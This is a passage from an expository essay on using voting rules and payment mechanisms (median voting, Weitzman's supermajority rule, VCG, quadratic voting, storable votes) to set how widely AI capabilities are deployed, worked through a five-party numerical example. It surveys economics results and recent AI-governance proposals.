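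The proof compares what a small increase does to losses with how the parties would vote on it. Let F(q) be the share of parties whose ideal level is at or below q. If the level rises slightly above q, those parties each lose another λ per unit, while the others, a share of 1 − F(q), each gain 1 − λ. The average loss per party therefore changes, per unit, by

λF(q) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − (1 − λ).

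This is negative while F(q), the share of parties that have reached their ideal, is below 1 − λ. Raising the level is therefore worthwhile until F(q) reaches 1 − λ, which happens at the level q*.

Voting also stops at q*. Every party with an ideal level at or below q* opposes an increase, so the share in favour is at most 1 − F(q*), which is no more than λ. Only parties with ideal levels below q* can want a decrease, and their share is no more than 1 − λ, so neither proposal can do better than tie. Conversely, a small enough increase has the support of every party that wants more, and a small enough decrease has the support of every party that wants less. A level that survives all such proposals must therefore meet the same two conditions as q*, which means it minimises the total loss.

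Unlike most existing supermajority rules, such as those for amending a constitution, Weitzman's rule makes it easy to lower the level. If every change took four votes out of five, the parties in the example could get stuck at any level from 2 to 8. A developer that got to level 8 before the first vote could keep the level there, since only three parties would vote to lower it. Under Weitzman's rule, two votes are enough to lower it. But lowering the level does little once a developer has published a model's weights, so the votes on raising it matter most for irreversible releases.

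In Moulin's terms, the rule with λ = 3/4 has three phantoms at 0 and one at 10, so it is strategy-proof. The table compares it with the other rules, first using the net benefits from the original example and then Weitzman's losses.

| How the parties set the level | Level | Total net benefit in the original example | Total loss if too much is three times as bad as too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest report | 1 | 22.5 | 5 |
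| Weitzman's rule, λ = 3/4 | 2 | 40 | 4.75 |
| Median, or averaging with exaggeration | 4 | 60 | 6.25 |
| Averaging with honest reports | 5 | 62.5 | 8 |
| Each party decides alone | 10 | 0 | 18.75 |

Whether the cautious rule is a good idea depends on which column is more accurate. If harm grows as in the original example, requiring a three-quarters majority forgoes a third of the benefit that the median would produce. If too much deployment is three times as bad as too little, the median sets the level too high. All the voting rules do better than leaving the decision to the party that wants the most deployment.

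### Who sets λ

Weitzman's theorem depends on his strong assumption that everyone has the same λ, but the calculation in his proof works under a slightly weaker condition. If the parties' λs differ but each party's two penalties add up to 1, the best level depends only on the average λ. The vote can miss the best level when some parties have more at stake than others. For example, if λ is 3/4 and party 1 loses twice as much per unit as everyone else in both directions, the best level falls to 1, but the vote still gives 2 because party 1 has only one vote.

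Even if the designer needs only an average λ, someone has to find it. A party that wants a low level has a reason to overstate how bad too much deployment would be, and nothing in the voting rule discourages this. Weitzman calls his own choice of 3/4 somewhat arbitrary and says that a less cautious person might prefer 2/3. Small groups can sometimes avoid having to agree on an exact value. In the five-party example, every λ between 0.6 and 0.8 gives level 2, so 2/3 and 3/4 lead to the same result.

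The timing matters more. Weitzman would like the parties to settle λ at a constitutional convention, well before anyone is ready to act and while they don't yet know which side they will be on. A party that thinks it equally likely to hold any of the five positions expects to bear the average loss, so it will want the rule that minimizes this loss. Once the parties know their ideal levels, choosing λ amounts to choosing the level. Party 1 will argue for a λ above 0.8 and party 10 for one below 0.2. A simple majority vote on λ would then produce a value near 1/2, which again leads to level 4.

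*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies which voting rules would survive a vote on themselves. In one version of its model, voters face yes-or-no proposals, and each voter has the same chance of favouring any given proposal, independently of the others. Simple majority is then the only rule that voters using it would never replace, because it puts the most people on the winning side. The model treats losing a vote as equally bad whether the change passes or fails, which limits how far this result counts against a three-quarters rule. Weitzman's case for a larger majority depends on one of these losses being worse than the other.

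It is probably too late for such a convention on AI capabilities that already exist, since developers and governments know roughly whether they want more deployment or less. A convention is more promising for capabilities that nobody has built yet. A government may not know whether it will host the company that builds one or only the hospitals exposed to it, and this ignorance makes it easier to agree on a fair λ.

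### When one scale isn't enough

All these results require single-peaked preferences, so they can fail if a government likes partial access least. Suppose three governments choose between no access (level 0), access for some countries (level 5) and access for all (level 10).

| Government | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B, moderate | 5 | 10 | 0 |
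| C, afraid of being left out | 10 | 0 | 5 |

A and C prefer 0 to 5, A and B prefer 5 to 10, and B and C prefer 10 to 0. Each level therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle. If the governments vote on two levels first and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order decides the outcome.

The median stops being strategy-proof too. If all three governments report their first choices, the median is 5, which is C's last choice. C can bring the level down to 0, which it prefers to 5, by reporting 0 instead of 10. An observer would then conclude from the reports that C wanted no deployment, even though it wanted the most deployment of the three.

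One party with two peaks doesn't always create a cycle. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) cites several empirical studies that suggest Condorcet cycles are rare in real elections. Discussion before the vote may also bring preferences closer to single-peaked. But elections don't usually involve the risk that a rival will obtain a weapon, so this evidence may not apply well to negotiations between governments over AI.

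When governments vote on several levels at once, such as breadth of access, computing power and safeguards, single-peaked preferences on each no longer rule out cycles, as Elkind and colleagues note. Taking the median of each quantity separately is still strategy-proof if what a party wants on one doesn't depend on the outcome of another, but often it does, or the quantities are arithmetically linked.

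Dietrich and List use economic forecasts to illustrate the second difficulty, but it arises just as easily with AI. Suppose three parties vote on how many copies of a model may run at once, how much computing power each copy may use, and how much all the copies may use in total.

| Party | Copies (thousands) | Power per copy | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 12 |
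| C | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 5 | 12 |

Every party's proposal is consistent, but the medians aren't, because 4 times 5 is 20, not 12. If the parties voted on only the first two quantities and calculated the total, they would get 20, although two of the three wanted 12 or less. Party B could then get the total it wanted by lying. If it reported 3 units of power per copy instead of 6, the median would fall to 3 and the total would be 12.

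Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another in this way, no rule that accepts every consistent set of reports can meet four conditions at once: it can't be manipulated, it always produces a consistent result, it treats participants alike, and it favours neither side when they split between two positions. Their theorem is about judgments of fact, but votes on linked levels have the same structure. Whoever decides which quantities are voted on and which are calculated from them therefore has some power over the result.

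### Proposals for AI

Developers currently set their own safety thresholds, with uneven results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" under its own framework, which led to extra safeguards and a Trusted Access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But Mythos Preview's result activated no safety protocol, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

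Bachmann and colleagues propose that stakeholders set such thresholds together, agreeing before development begins on the measures that matter and on binding values that the finished system must reach. They suggest choosing the values with procedures based on the median, to limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. A median also needs only an ordering, so an official could count a missing threshold as "no limit" and place it at the top of the list, whereas an average couldn't include it.

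The stakeholders would first need to agree on what to measure. Bachmann and colleagues suggest electing a small set of measures, much as voters elect a committee. They know of no existing work on choosing measures and thresholds together, and call this an open problem. The gap is serious because a party may accept a lenient threshold on one measure only if the threshold on another is strict. The stakeholders may also have to decide at the end whether a system has met the threshold, which can be unclear.

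Other proposals define an acceptable range instead of one level. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options deserve society's consent and leave the choice among them for later. Their simplest rule accepts every option that at least a fixed share of voters approve. Suppose each party in the five-party example approves any level that leaves it no worse off than no deployment. Party 1 approves levels up to 2, party 2 up to 4 and party 4 up to 8, while parties 8 and 10 approve the whole scale. Levels up to 8 are therefore acceptable if the rule requires three approvals, but only levels up to 4 if it requires four.

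Dong and colleagues also consider giving minorities veto power in proportion to their size. A group with a fifth of the voters can block an option if its members all disapprove of it and all prefer more than four fifths of the available options to it. For a group with two fifths of the voters, the threshold falls to three fifths of the options. Under this rule, Parties 1 and 2 can jointly block every level above 6, even though a majority would accept up to 8.

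The parties may answer differently if they know that party 10 will push deployment to whatever limit the others accept. Party 4 then has no reason to approve level 8 and does best to approve nothing above 4. The other parties should also stop at their own ideal levels. The highest level with three approvals is then 4, the median, and the highest with four approvals is 2, the same as under Weitzman's rule. Approval voting on a ceiling therefore gives much the same results as voting on the level itself when a free driver will push deployment up to that ceiling.

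*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) sets the strictest standard, requiring a deployment choice to meet every stakeholder's minimum requirements. An algorithm proposes choices, which may involve chance, and each stakeholder answers only yes or no. The algorithm either finds a choice that everyone accepts or establishes that none exists. In the five-party example, unanimity would allow levels up to 2. But a single stakeholder that accepts nothing could block deployment completely, while under the median its vote would count no more than any other.

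*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents already in use, bases the level of an agent's computing power on its support among stakeholders. An agent gets no computing power until its supporters outweigh its opponents by a minimum margin. Beyond that, its power grows continuously with the margin, up to a fixed safety ceiling. Stakeholders' support cannot raise this ceiling, so for a dangerous capability the most important number, the ceiling itself, would be set outside the procedure.

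A last group of proposals applies voting to a system's behaviour, which involves thousands of small decisions instead of one level. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that a separate vote on each decision the system may face is strategy-proof, provided that voting for an answer never makes it less likely. Separate votes don't produce the contradictions that Dietrich and List describe, because for any combination of results, some single model has the same effect on people's welfare, on average, or comes as close as desired. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. If the list leaves out something people care about, the guarantee holds only approximately.

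One rule of this kind picks a person at random for each decision and follows that person's wishes. Standard training on human feedback comes close to this rule when the people giving feedback answer consistently, since pooling their answers has the same average effect as consulting one of them at random. In theory, the rule can lose almost all of the possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The paper tested it on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the losses were limited because no such conflict arose. Deploying a dangerous capability could easily create one, if most people gained a little convenience and a few countries faced serious attacks.

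## Payments that make honest reports pay

The median rule resists exaggeration because it ignores how much each party cares. Averaging uses that information but lets parties exaggerate without penalty. An official who charged parties for the effect of their reports on everyone else could use the full reports and still trust them. Plassmann and Tideman trace the history of this idea and state the principle behind it, that an efficient outcome requires all parties to bear the marginal costs of their actions.

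### Charging each party for its influence

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who developed its parts between 1961 and 1973, puts this principle into practice. Each party reports its net benefit at every possible level, and the official chooses the level with the highest total. The official then works out which level would have been best for the other parties alone. In the standard version, which Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, attributes to Clarke, a party pays

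(the others' total at the level best for them) − (the others' total at the chosen level).

In the five-party example, honest reports lead to the efficient level, 5. Without party 10, the other four would do best at level 3.75, where their benefits total 28.125. At level 5 their benefits total 25, so party 10 pays the difference, 3.125.

| Party (ideal level) | Level best for the other four | Payment | Net benefit after payment |
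|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | −9.5 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 1.125 | −3.625 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.125 | 7.375 |
| 8 | 4.25 | 1.125 | 26.375 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 3.125 | 34.375 |
| Sum | | 7.5 | 55 |

After payments, each party has its own benefit from the chosen level, plus the others' total reported benefit at that level, minus an amount that its own report can't affect. It therefore wants the level that maximises its true benefit plus the others' reported benefits, and the official chooses that level if the party reports honestly. This holds whatever the others report, so no party can gain by misreporting its benefit, and the mechanism is strategy-proof.

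As under averaging, party 8 can raise the level to 5.4 by reporting an ideal level of 10. It gains 1.12 from the higher level, but its payment rises from 1.125 to 2.645, so it ends up 0.4 worse off.

The payments don't compensate parties for their losses. Party 1 loses 7.5 from the deployment and then pays another 2, because including it lowers the level from 6, which the others would have preferred, to 5. An official can reduce what each party pays by adding a refund, as long as the refund doesn't depend on that party's own report. Holmstrom (1979) proved that when the possible benefit functions form a smoothly connected family, every strategy-proof mechanism that chooses the efficient level uses VCG payments plus refunds of this kind.

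### Where the money goes

The payments in the example total 7.5. If that money leaves the group, the parties keep 55, less than the 60 they would get under the median rule without payments. The official could give the money to outsiders, but a shared capability affects everyone, so outsiders are hard to find.

Returning the money in equal shares would give parties a reason to misreport, since each could increase its share by increasing the total. Party 8 would do best to report about 8.9, and party 1 would report 0.

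A more careful refund works in this example. The payments total the sum of ten amounts, one for each pair of parties. Each amount is the squared difference between the pair's ideal levels, divided by 40. The official divides each pair's amount equally among the three parties outside the pair, so no party's refund depends on its own report. The group gets back all 7.5, including 1.96 for party 4 and 0.96 for party 10, and the total net benefit is again 62.5. Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, discovered that the budget can balance in this way for benefits of the form used here. It takes at least three parties, because with two there is nobody outside the pair.

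The refund works only if the official knows that harm grows in the same way for everyone and that only the gains differ. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, consider the reverse case, in which everyone gains equally from each unit but only the parties themselves know how fast their harm grows. They prove that no refund can then balance the budget. They suspected that the example's type of benefit function was the only interesting one that allowed balance, but Liu and Tian (1999), in *A characterization of the existence of optimal dominant strategy mechanisms*, later found others. Governments deciding on an AI capability are closer to the reverse case, because outsiders know especially little about how badly a country's hospitals and power grid would suffer.

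The official has even fewer options if they know only that each party's benefit follows a smooth concave curve with a single peak. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, prove that, under some technical conditions, a strategy-proof rule that treats parties alike and balances the budget must sort the parties' ideal levels and pick the one at a fixed position, such as the median. Such a rule doesn't need payments to make reports honest.

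A lottery avoids this problem. The official draws one party at random, ignores its report, runs VCG among the rest and gives the drawn party all the money they pay. The budget balances for any benefit functions, and nobody gains by lying. In the example, the level is 3.75 if the official draws party 10 and 6 if the official draws party 1. The total net benefit averages 60.6, slightly more than under the median. But it would be hard to persuade a government to accept a one-in-five chance of having no say over a dangerous capability, even if it received the money in return.

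### When a vote does better

Drexl and Kleiner asked in *Why Voting?* when a group should vote instead of using payments. They studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a particular model, and counted money that leaves the group as a loss. In their smallest example, two members each value the proposal at some amount between −3 and 3, with every amount equally likely. If the values were public, the members could expect a total benefit of 1. VCG leads to the same decisions, but the payments reduce the expected benefit to 0.5. Approving the proposal only when both members agree, with no payments, gives 0.75.

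Their general result is that the best mechanism is a vote with a suitable threshold. It assumes that

- the mechanism is strategy-proof, treats members alike and involves no lottery;
- no outsider adds money, and members may stay out of the procedure but still have to live with its result;
- the members' values are independent draws from one distribution, in which extreme values are rare enough.

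Refunds don't help here. Suppose the proposal would pass even if a certain member were indifferent. If that member copies the report of the keenest supporter, the proposal would still pass without either of them, so no single member's report is decisive, nobody pays, and there is no money to refund. Since a member's refund can't depend on its own report, this member's refund must be zero whatever it reports.

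The best threshold depends on how strongly the two sides feel. If opponents lose L on average and supporters gain G, the proposal should need a fraction L/(L + G) of the votes to pass. When opponents lose three times as much as supporters gain, that fraction is three quarters, which matches Weitzman's theorem.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions satisfy it, but it fails when a few members have far more at stake than the rest. Drexl and Kleiner find that with sufficiently heavy tails, VCG becomes the best mechanism, even though its payments are lost. A capability that slightly helps most countries and exposes a few to devastating attacks might well be such a case. VCG is also best in large groups if nobody knows beforehand which side will feel more strongly, because no threshold set in advance can be right in every case. The result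 also doesn't hold for every choice of a level, as the balanced refunds in the five-party example show.

Having a large group doesn't by itself favour payments over voting. Defenders of VCG have argued since the 1970s that the lost payments become negligible when many people take part, and Hellwig (2021) proves a version of this in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*. But Drexl and Kleiner reply that a well-chosen voting threshold also comes close to the ideal in large groups.

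### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to keep the money in the group by relaxing strategy-proofness. In their 1979 mechanism, which Kenneth Arrow devised independently, each party pays for the expected effect of its report on the others, instead of the actual effect. The expected effect depends only on the party's own report and on shared beliefs about the others. The official can therefore pass the money on to the other parties without their reports affecting how much they receive.

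Suppose everyone in the five-party example believes that the others' ideal levels are independent draws with an average of 5. A party that reports r then pays 0.08(r − 5)². Party 10 pays 2, party 1 pays 1.28, and all five together pay 4.8. Each payment is split equally among the other four parties. On net, party 10 pays 1.30 and party 1 pays 0.40, while party 4 gains 1.10 and parties 2 and 8 gain 0.30 each. The level is 5 and the total net benefit is 62.5.

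Honesty is now a party's best policy only if the others are honest and the party shares the official's beliefs. If party 8 thinks the others' ideal levels average 3, it expects the level to be lower than it wants, and the official's formula undercharges it for pushing the level up, so its best report is 9.6. Hellwig shows that this weakness is unavoidable for a yes-or-no decision with more than two participants, because no mechanism that treats them alike can be efficient, balance the budget and keep honesty worthwhile whatever the shared beliefs are.

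Beliefs of this kind are plausible for a decision that a group makes often, because its members can learn from the record, but much less plausible for a new AI capability. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) raises the same difficulty for AI agents that negotiate building renovations. When parties can't agree on the probabilities of the futures that matter, no shared starting belief is defensible, and a mechanism that rewards honesty under one belief may not do so under another.

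### The right to refuse

Parties 1 and 2 lose under all these mechanisms. A government can usually decline to sign an agreement that harms it, so suppose any party may refuse and one refusal keeps the level at 0. If the official knew everyone's values, this right to refuse would not be an obstacle, because the winners at level 5 could easily pay the 10 needed to compensate parties 1 and 2.

If the official has to rely on the parties' own reports, promising to compensate every reported loss encourages false claims. Suppose party 1 reports an ideal level of 0. The official sets the level at 4.8 and pays party 1 11.52, the loss to a party with that ideal. Party 1's true loss is only 6.72, so it makes a profit of 4.8. Party 4 can also profit from a false report, even though it gains from deployment. If it reports an ideal level of 0, the official sets the level at 4.2 and pays it 8.82 in compensation,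 although that level actually benefits it by 7.98.

The official must make honest reports pay each party at least as much as pretending to be harmed, and this is expensive. If ideal levels could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, a strategy-proof mechanism that always chooses the efficient level and never leaves anyone worse off must give the five parties a total of 106.5. Level 5 produces only 62.5, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 44.

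Without that outside money, the parties cannot reach the efficient level. Laffont and Maskin (1982) prove that if every party may refuse, the only strategy-proof rule of the kind they study that needs no subsidy picks the lowest of the parties' ideal levels. In the example, that is level 1, which gives a total net benefit of 22.5. Kuzmics and Steg describe a similar restriction for yes-or-no projects in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget* (2017). With two parties, every strategy-proof mechanism that is voluntary and balances its budget sets a threshold for each party in advance and approves the project only if each party's value reaches its own threshold.

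### Why larger groups fail to agree

Even if we relax strategy-proofness, giving everyone a veto can still block efficient decisions. The piano sale shows this for two people, and the problem gets worse as more people have to agree. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a firm that must compensate residents before it may build a polluting plant. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions in general. They proved that if everyone must agree, and each person's value is private and independent of the others', the probability that the group approves an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the group grows.

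Suppose a developer wants to release a model that would harm each of n countries by an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The developer gains 0.6 per country, and the average harm is 0.5. The release is more likely to be worthwhile overall when there are more countries, with a probability of 78% for five and 86% for ten. Suppose the developer splits its whole gain equally, offering 0.6 to each country, and goes ahead only if all accept. A country accepts if its harm is below 0.6, so the probability that all accept is 8% with five countries and 0.6% with ten.

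A scheme that pays more to countries reporting greater harm could do better, but in a large group each country has a reason to exaggerate. Its report hardly affects whether the release goes ahead, so it risks almost nothing by claiming the greatest possible harm. To keep countries honest, the developer would have to pay nearly all of them as if their harm were 1, but it has only 0.6 for each. Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everyone knows that going ahead is efficient, yet the probability of agreement falls to zero as the group grows.

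The result would not hold if the developer gained more than 1 per country, because it could then pay every country for the worst possible harm and nobody would need to report anything. An outside donor could also cover the shortfall, as in the five-party example.

Another solution is to sign the contract early. Goldluecke and Schmitz (2018) note that in a two-party version of Rob's problem, the parties reach the efficient outcome if they sign before the victim learns how much the pollution will harm it, because the victim then has no private information to exploit. This supports Weitzman's case for settling the rules early, but adds the condition that governments can't withdraw once they learn how much they stand to gain or lose.

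The parties could also give up the veto. In *Why Voting?*, members can stay out of the procedure but must still live with its result, which gives them a much weaker right than a veto. *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* considers a group that will hold a majority vote if its members can't agree on anything better. In some cases, an efficient mechanism with a balanced budget can then leave every member at least as well off, in expectation, as the vote would. People who care little about a project may prefer such a mechanism because a majority could make them contribute more. The outcome each party expects if talks fail therefore matters as much as the design of the payments.

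A more theoretical solution relies on correlation between the parties' values. If countries with similar infrastructure suffer similar harm, the official can check each report against the others and reward those that fit. Hellwig notes that these schemes tend to fail when beliefs differ slightly from what the designer assumed. They may also need to fine parties whose reports don't fit. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Pesendorfer (1998) found that if residents can never be made to pay, the limits on what a mechanism can achieve are similar to those when harms are independent.

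### Collusion, wealth and irreparable harm

Freitas and Maldonado, in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, observe that mechanisms of this family have seen little practical use, partly because of their undesirable properties. Vulnerability to collusion is one of the worst. Suppose a release would bring two developers 10 each and cost everyone else 100 in total. Under VCG, if each developer reports a gain of 101, the release goes ahead. Neither developer pays anything, because the other's report would have been enough. In the five-party example, parties 1 and 2 both gain if they both report an ideal level of 0, even without paying each other. Laffont and Maskin prove that, for most families of benefit functions, no efficient mechanism is safe if even one pair of parties can collude. Collusion worries some economists less in a large population, where a few colluders have little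 influence, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

VCG also measures how much a party cares by how much it would pay. A poor country and a rich company may suffer equally from a bad decision yet be willing to pay very different amounts to avoid it. If party 1 can afford to report only half of its true gains and losses, the chosen level rises from 5 to about 5.4, even though no party's interests have changed.

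Singh and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using payments for a narrower purpose. In their proposal, an AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its prices according to its test results. The regulator sets the terms so that a provider with a non-compliant model can't expect to earn back the fee and therefore stays away. Each provider faces these terms separately, so the terms don't set a common level for all parties. The terms can also fail when the regulator has a checklist of requirements, even if it could enforce each one on its own.

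Payments are least suited to harms that money can't repair. Suppose party 1 believes that any level above 3 threatens its survival, and that no sum would make up for this. An honest report then assigns an unlimited loss to those levels, which amounts to a veto. VCG charges party 1 for the loss this veto imposes on the others. The other four would have chosen level 6 and together lose 18 by stopping at 3, so party 1 owes 18. If it can't pay, it has to report a smaller loss and accept more danger. A cap on reports would remove the veto, but it would also treat the destruction of a country as a loss that enough money could offset.

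## Votes that register how much each party cares

A majority vote does not measure how much each party cares, while VCG requires every party to report its net benefit at every level. Several procedures between these two let a party add weight to its vote when it has more at stake, by giving up money or influence over other decisions.

### Buying votes at a rising price

Under quadratic voting, each party buys votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v². One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Parties can also buy fractions of a vote. The side with more votes wins.

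Suppose the five parties vote on raising the level from 4 to 5. A party with ideal level a gains a − 4.5 from the increase, so the parties' stakes are −3.5, −2.5, −0.5, 3.5 and 5.5. Three of the five would lose, so a majority vote keeps the level at 4. But the stakes add up to 2.5, so the increase is worthwhile overall.

Let s be the size of a party's stake and p the chance that one more vote changes the result. Another vote is then worth ps to the party. The price of an additional vote is 2v when the party already has v votes, so it stops buying when 2v = ps, or v = ps/2. If all five parties believe that p is 0.4, each buys 0.2 votes per unit of stake.

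| Party (ideal level) | Stake in moving from 4 to 5 | Votes bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | 0.7 against | 0.49 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 against | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.1 against | 0.01 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.7 for | 0.49 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.1 for | 1.21 |

The increase passes by 1.8 votes to 1.3. If the parties then voted on going from 5 to 6, the stakes would add up to −2.5 and the proposal would fail, so a series of such votes would stop at the efficient level.

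Lalley and Weyl point out in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to stakes. If v votes cost v⁴, parties would buy votes in proportion to the cube roots of their stakes, and level 4 would win because it has more supporters. At a constant price per vote, a party would either buy nothing or keep buying until its own votes determined the outcome, so the party with the most at stake would tend to decide alone.

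Like VCG, quadratic voting favours richer parties. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic voting*, describe a version in which people spend "voice credits" instead of money. If every party receives the same number of credits and can spend them on many different questions, a rich party has no advantage. The credits then show how much a party cares about one question compared with the others, but no longer how much it cares compared with other parties.

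### Why the proof needs many voters

The calculation above assumed that every party faces the same p and that its own purchases don't affect p. Neither assumption holds in a group of five. If party 1 knew the figures in the table, it could defeat the increase by buying slightly more than 1.2 votes instead of 0.7. Its cost would rise from 0.49 to about 1.44, but it would avoid a loss of 3.5. Party 10 would then want more votes, party 1 would respond, and the bidding would have no natural end.

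Lalley and Weyl proved that this problem fades as the number of voters grows. In their model, voters choose between two options. Each voter's stake is drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows, and no stake can exceed a fixed limit. As the number of voters increases, the expected share of the possible benefit that the group loses falls towards zero. When the stakes average zero, so that neither side starts with an advantage, nearly everyone buys votes in proportion to their stake, as in the simple argument.

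When most of the stakes favour one side, that side's expected lead can settle at a size that only an opponent with almost the largest possible stake would pay to overcome. If the side expected to win narrowly, many opponents would each find it worth buying enough votes to reverse the result. If it expected to win by a wide margin, its supporters would stop buying extra votes because those votes would be worthless. Lalley and Weyl use the term "extremist" for an opponent with a large enough stake to reverse the result alone, which can happen even when it leaves the group as a whole worse off. The chance that the group contains an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so it is tiny among millions.

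The theorem behind this argument describes the limit as the number of parties grows, so it gives no guarantee for five developers or twenty governments. It also assumes that the parties' stakes are independent, but countries with similar infrastructure are likely to gain and lose together.

The theorem is also restricted to choices between two options. Lalley and Weyl note that it has no direct implications for a quantity that can vary continuously, such as a level. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard, who first proposed quadratic prices, designed them for such quantities, but assumed that the parties know one another's preferences.

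A simple version works in the five-party example. Suppose each party can push the level up or down by any amount x at a cost of x². Each party pushes until pushing further would cost it more than it would gain, which gives x = (a − q)/2, where a is the party's preferred level and q is the final level. If the level starts at 5, the pushes are −2, −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which cancel out. If it starts anywhere else, repeated rounds bring it closer to 5.

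The parties spend 15 in every round, even when the level doesn't move. Unlike under VCG, the official can return this money in equal shares. The refund lowers the price of pushing by the same fraction for everyone, so the pushes still cancel at 5. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser later proposed a procedure with repeated rounds and conjectured that it would reach the efficient level even when preferences are private.

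### Splitting purchases and forming blocs

A rising price gives buyers a reason to pose as several people. Two votes cost 4 from one account but only 2 when split between two accounts. Splitting v votes evenly across n accounts reduces the cost from v² to v²/n. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes fake identities as an especially acute problem where AI agents can open accounts cheaply, and adds that voters can also be open to bribes. A government would be hard to fake, but a company could act through subsidiaries.

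Real parties can get much the same result by cooperating. Suppose parties 1, 2 and 4 agree that each will buy votes as if it held their combined stake of 6.5. Each then buys 1.3 votes, for a total of 3.9. If parties 8 and 10 do the same with their combined stake of 9, each buys 1.8, for a total of 3.6. The increase now fails, although nobody's interests have changed. When both sides coordinate fully, each side's votes are proportional to its combined stake multiplied by its number of members, so the side with more members has an advantage that efficiency doesn't justify.

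A party that can see the running total before it votes knows exactly how many votes it needs, as party 1 did above. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) therefore concludes that quadratic voting needs secret ballots, which cryptography can provide.

### When voters differ in evidence

Quadratic voting measures how much each party cares, which is the wrong quantity to measure if the parties want the same thing but disagree about the facts. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) shows that quadratic voting can do worse in that case than linear voting, in which each vote costs the same.

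Suppose two governments want to approve a model only if it is safe, and the right decision is worth 20 to each. Government A's test gives the right answer 90% of the time and government B's 75% of the time. B has bought one vote and A has bought none, so B's test decides. If A bought two votes, it would take over the decision and raise the chance of getting it right from 75% to 90%, which is worth 3 to A. At a price of 1 per vote, two votes cost 2, so A buys them. Under quadratic voting they cost 4, so A doesn't buy them and B's less accurate test decides.

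Quadratic voting doesn't always lead to this mistake. Both systems have an equilibrium in which A buys one vote and B buys none, but only quadratic voting also has one in which B wins. The example also depends on treating a tie as a wrong decision, as Benhaim and colleagues do in their main model. If a coin toss settled ties, A could force a tie by buying one vote, gaining 1.5 at a cost of 1, and B would no longer have a reason to buy its vote.

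Selling votes can be a poor idea even when everyone is equally well informed. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, a simple majority is right 78% of the time. Benhaim and colleagues prove that neither linear nor quadratic voting can improve on one vote each in this case. Both can do worse. Once one voter has bought a vote, the other two may prefer to save their money, which leaves the group relying on a single opinion.

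Quadratic voting is therefore a poor way to decide how dangerous a model is. It makes more sense when the parties agree on the danger but want different levels of deployment.

### Saving votes for later

A committee that meets regularly can let members show how strongly they feel about a decision without using money. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed giving each member one vote per meeting, which they may use or save. A member who abstains at the first meeting can cast up to two votes at the second. Casella had the European Union in mind, where she thought a country needs more influence when a vital interest is at stake but should have to give something up for it. Her main example is the council of the European Central Bank, which decides every month whether to change interest rates.

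The simplest case has two members and two meetings. At each meeting, a member's preference is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Its sign shows whether the member wants the change, and its size shows how strongly. At the second meeting both members use all their remaining votes, so the only choice is whether to use a vote at the first. Casella shows that a member should use the vote at the first meeting if the preference is stronger than 1/2, the average strength, and otherwise save it.

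Under ordinary voting, each member's expected benefit over the two meetings is 0.25. With storable votes it is about 0.28, or 12.5% more, because members win more often when they care more. A perfectly informed official who maximised the total could give each member 0.33, so storable votes close three eighths of the gap between ordinary voting and that maximum.

Members don't need to calculate well for this to work. If the second meeting matters as much as the first, a member benefits from any cut-off between 0 and 1, whatever cut-off the other uses. In the laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), subjects used more votes when they cared more. They didn't follow the strategy that theory recommends, but the group still came remarkably close to the efficiency that theory predicts.

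With more than two members, the gain is no longer certain. Casella found counterexamples, but her analysis suggests that storable votes still help if there are enough voters, if preferences aren't too polarised, or if the committee meets often enough. Whoever controls the agenda can also gain power by influencing when others use up their votes. Casella (2011) studied this problem with a simpler system, in which members have their regular votes plus one bonus vote to use on any proposal. When the agenda is fixed in advance, a single bonus vote can improve on majority voting.

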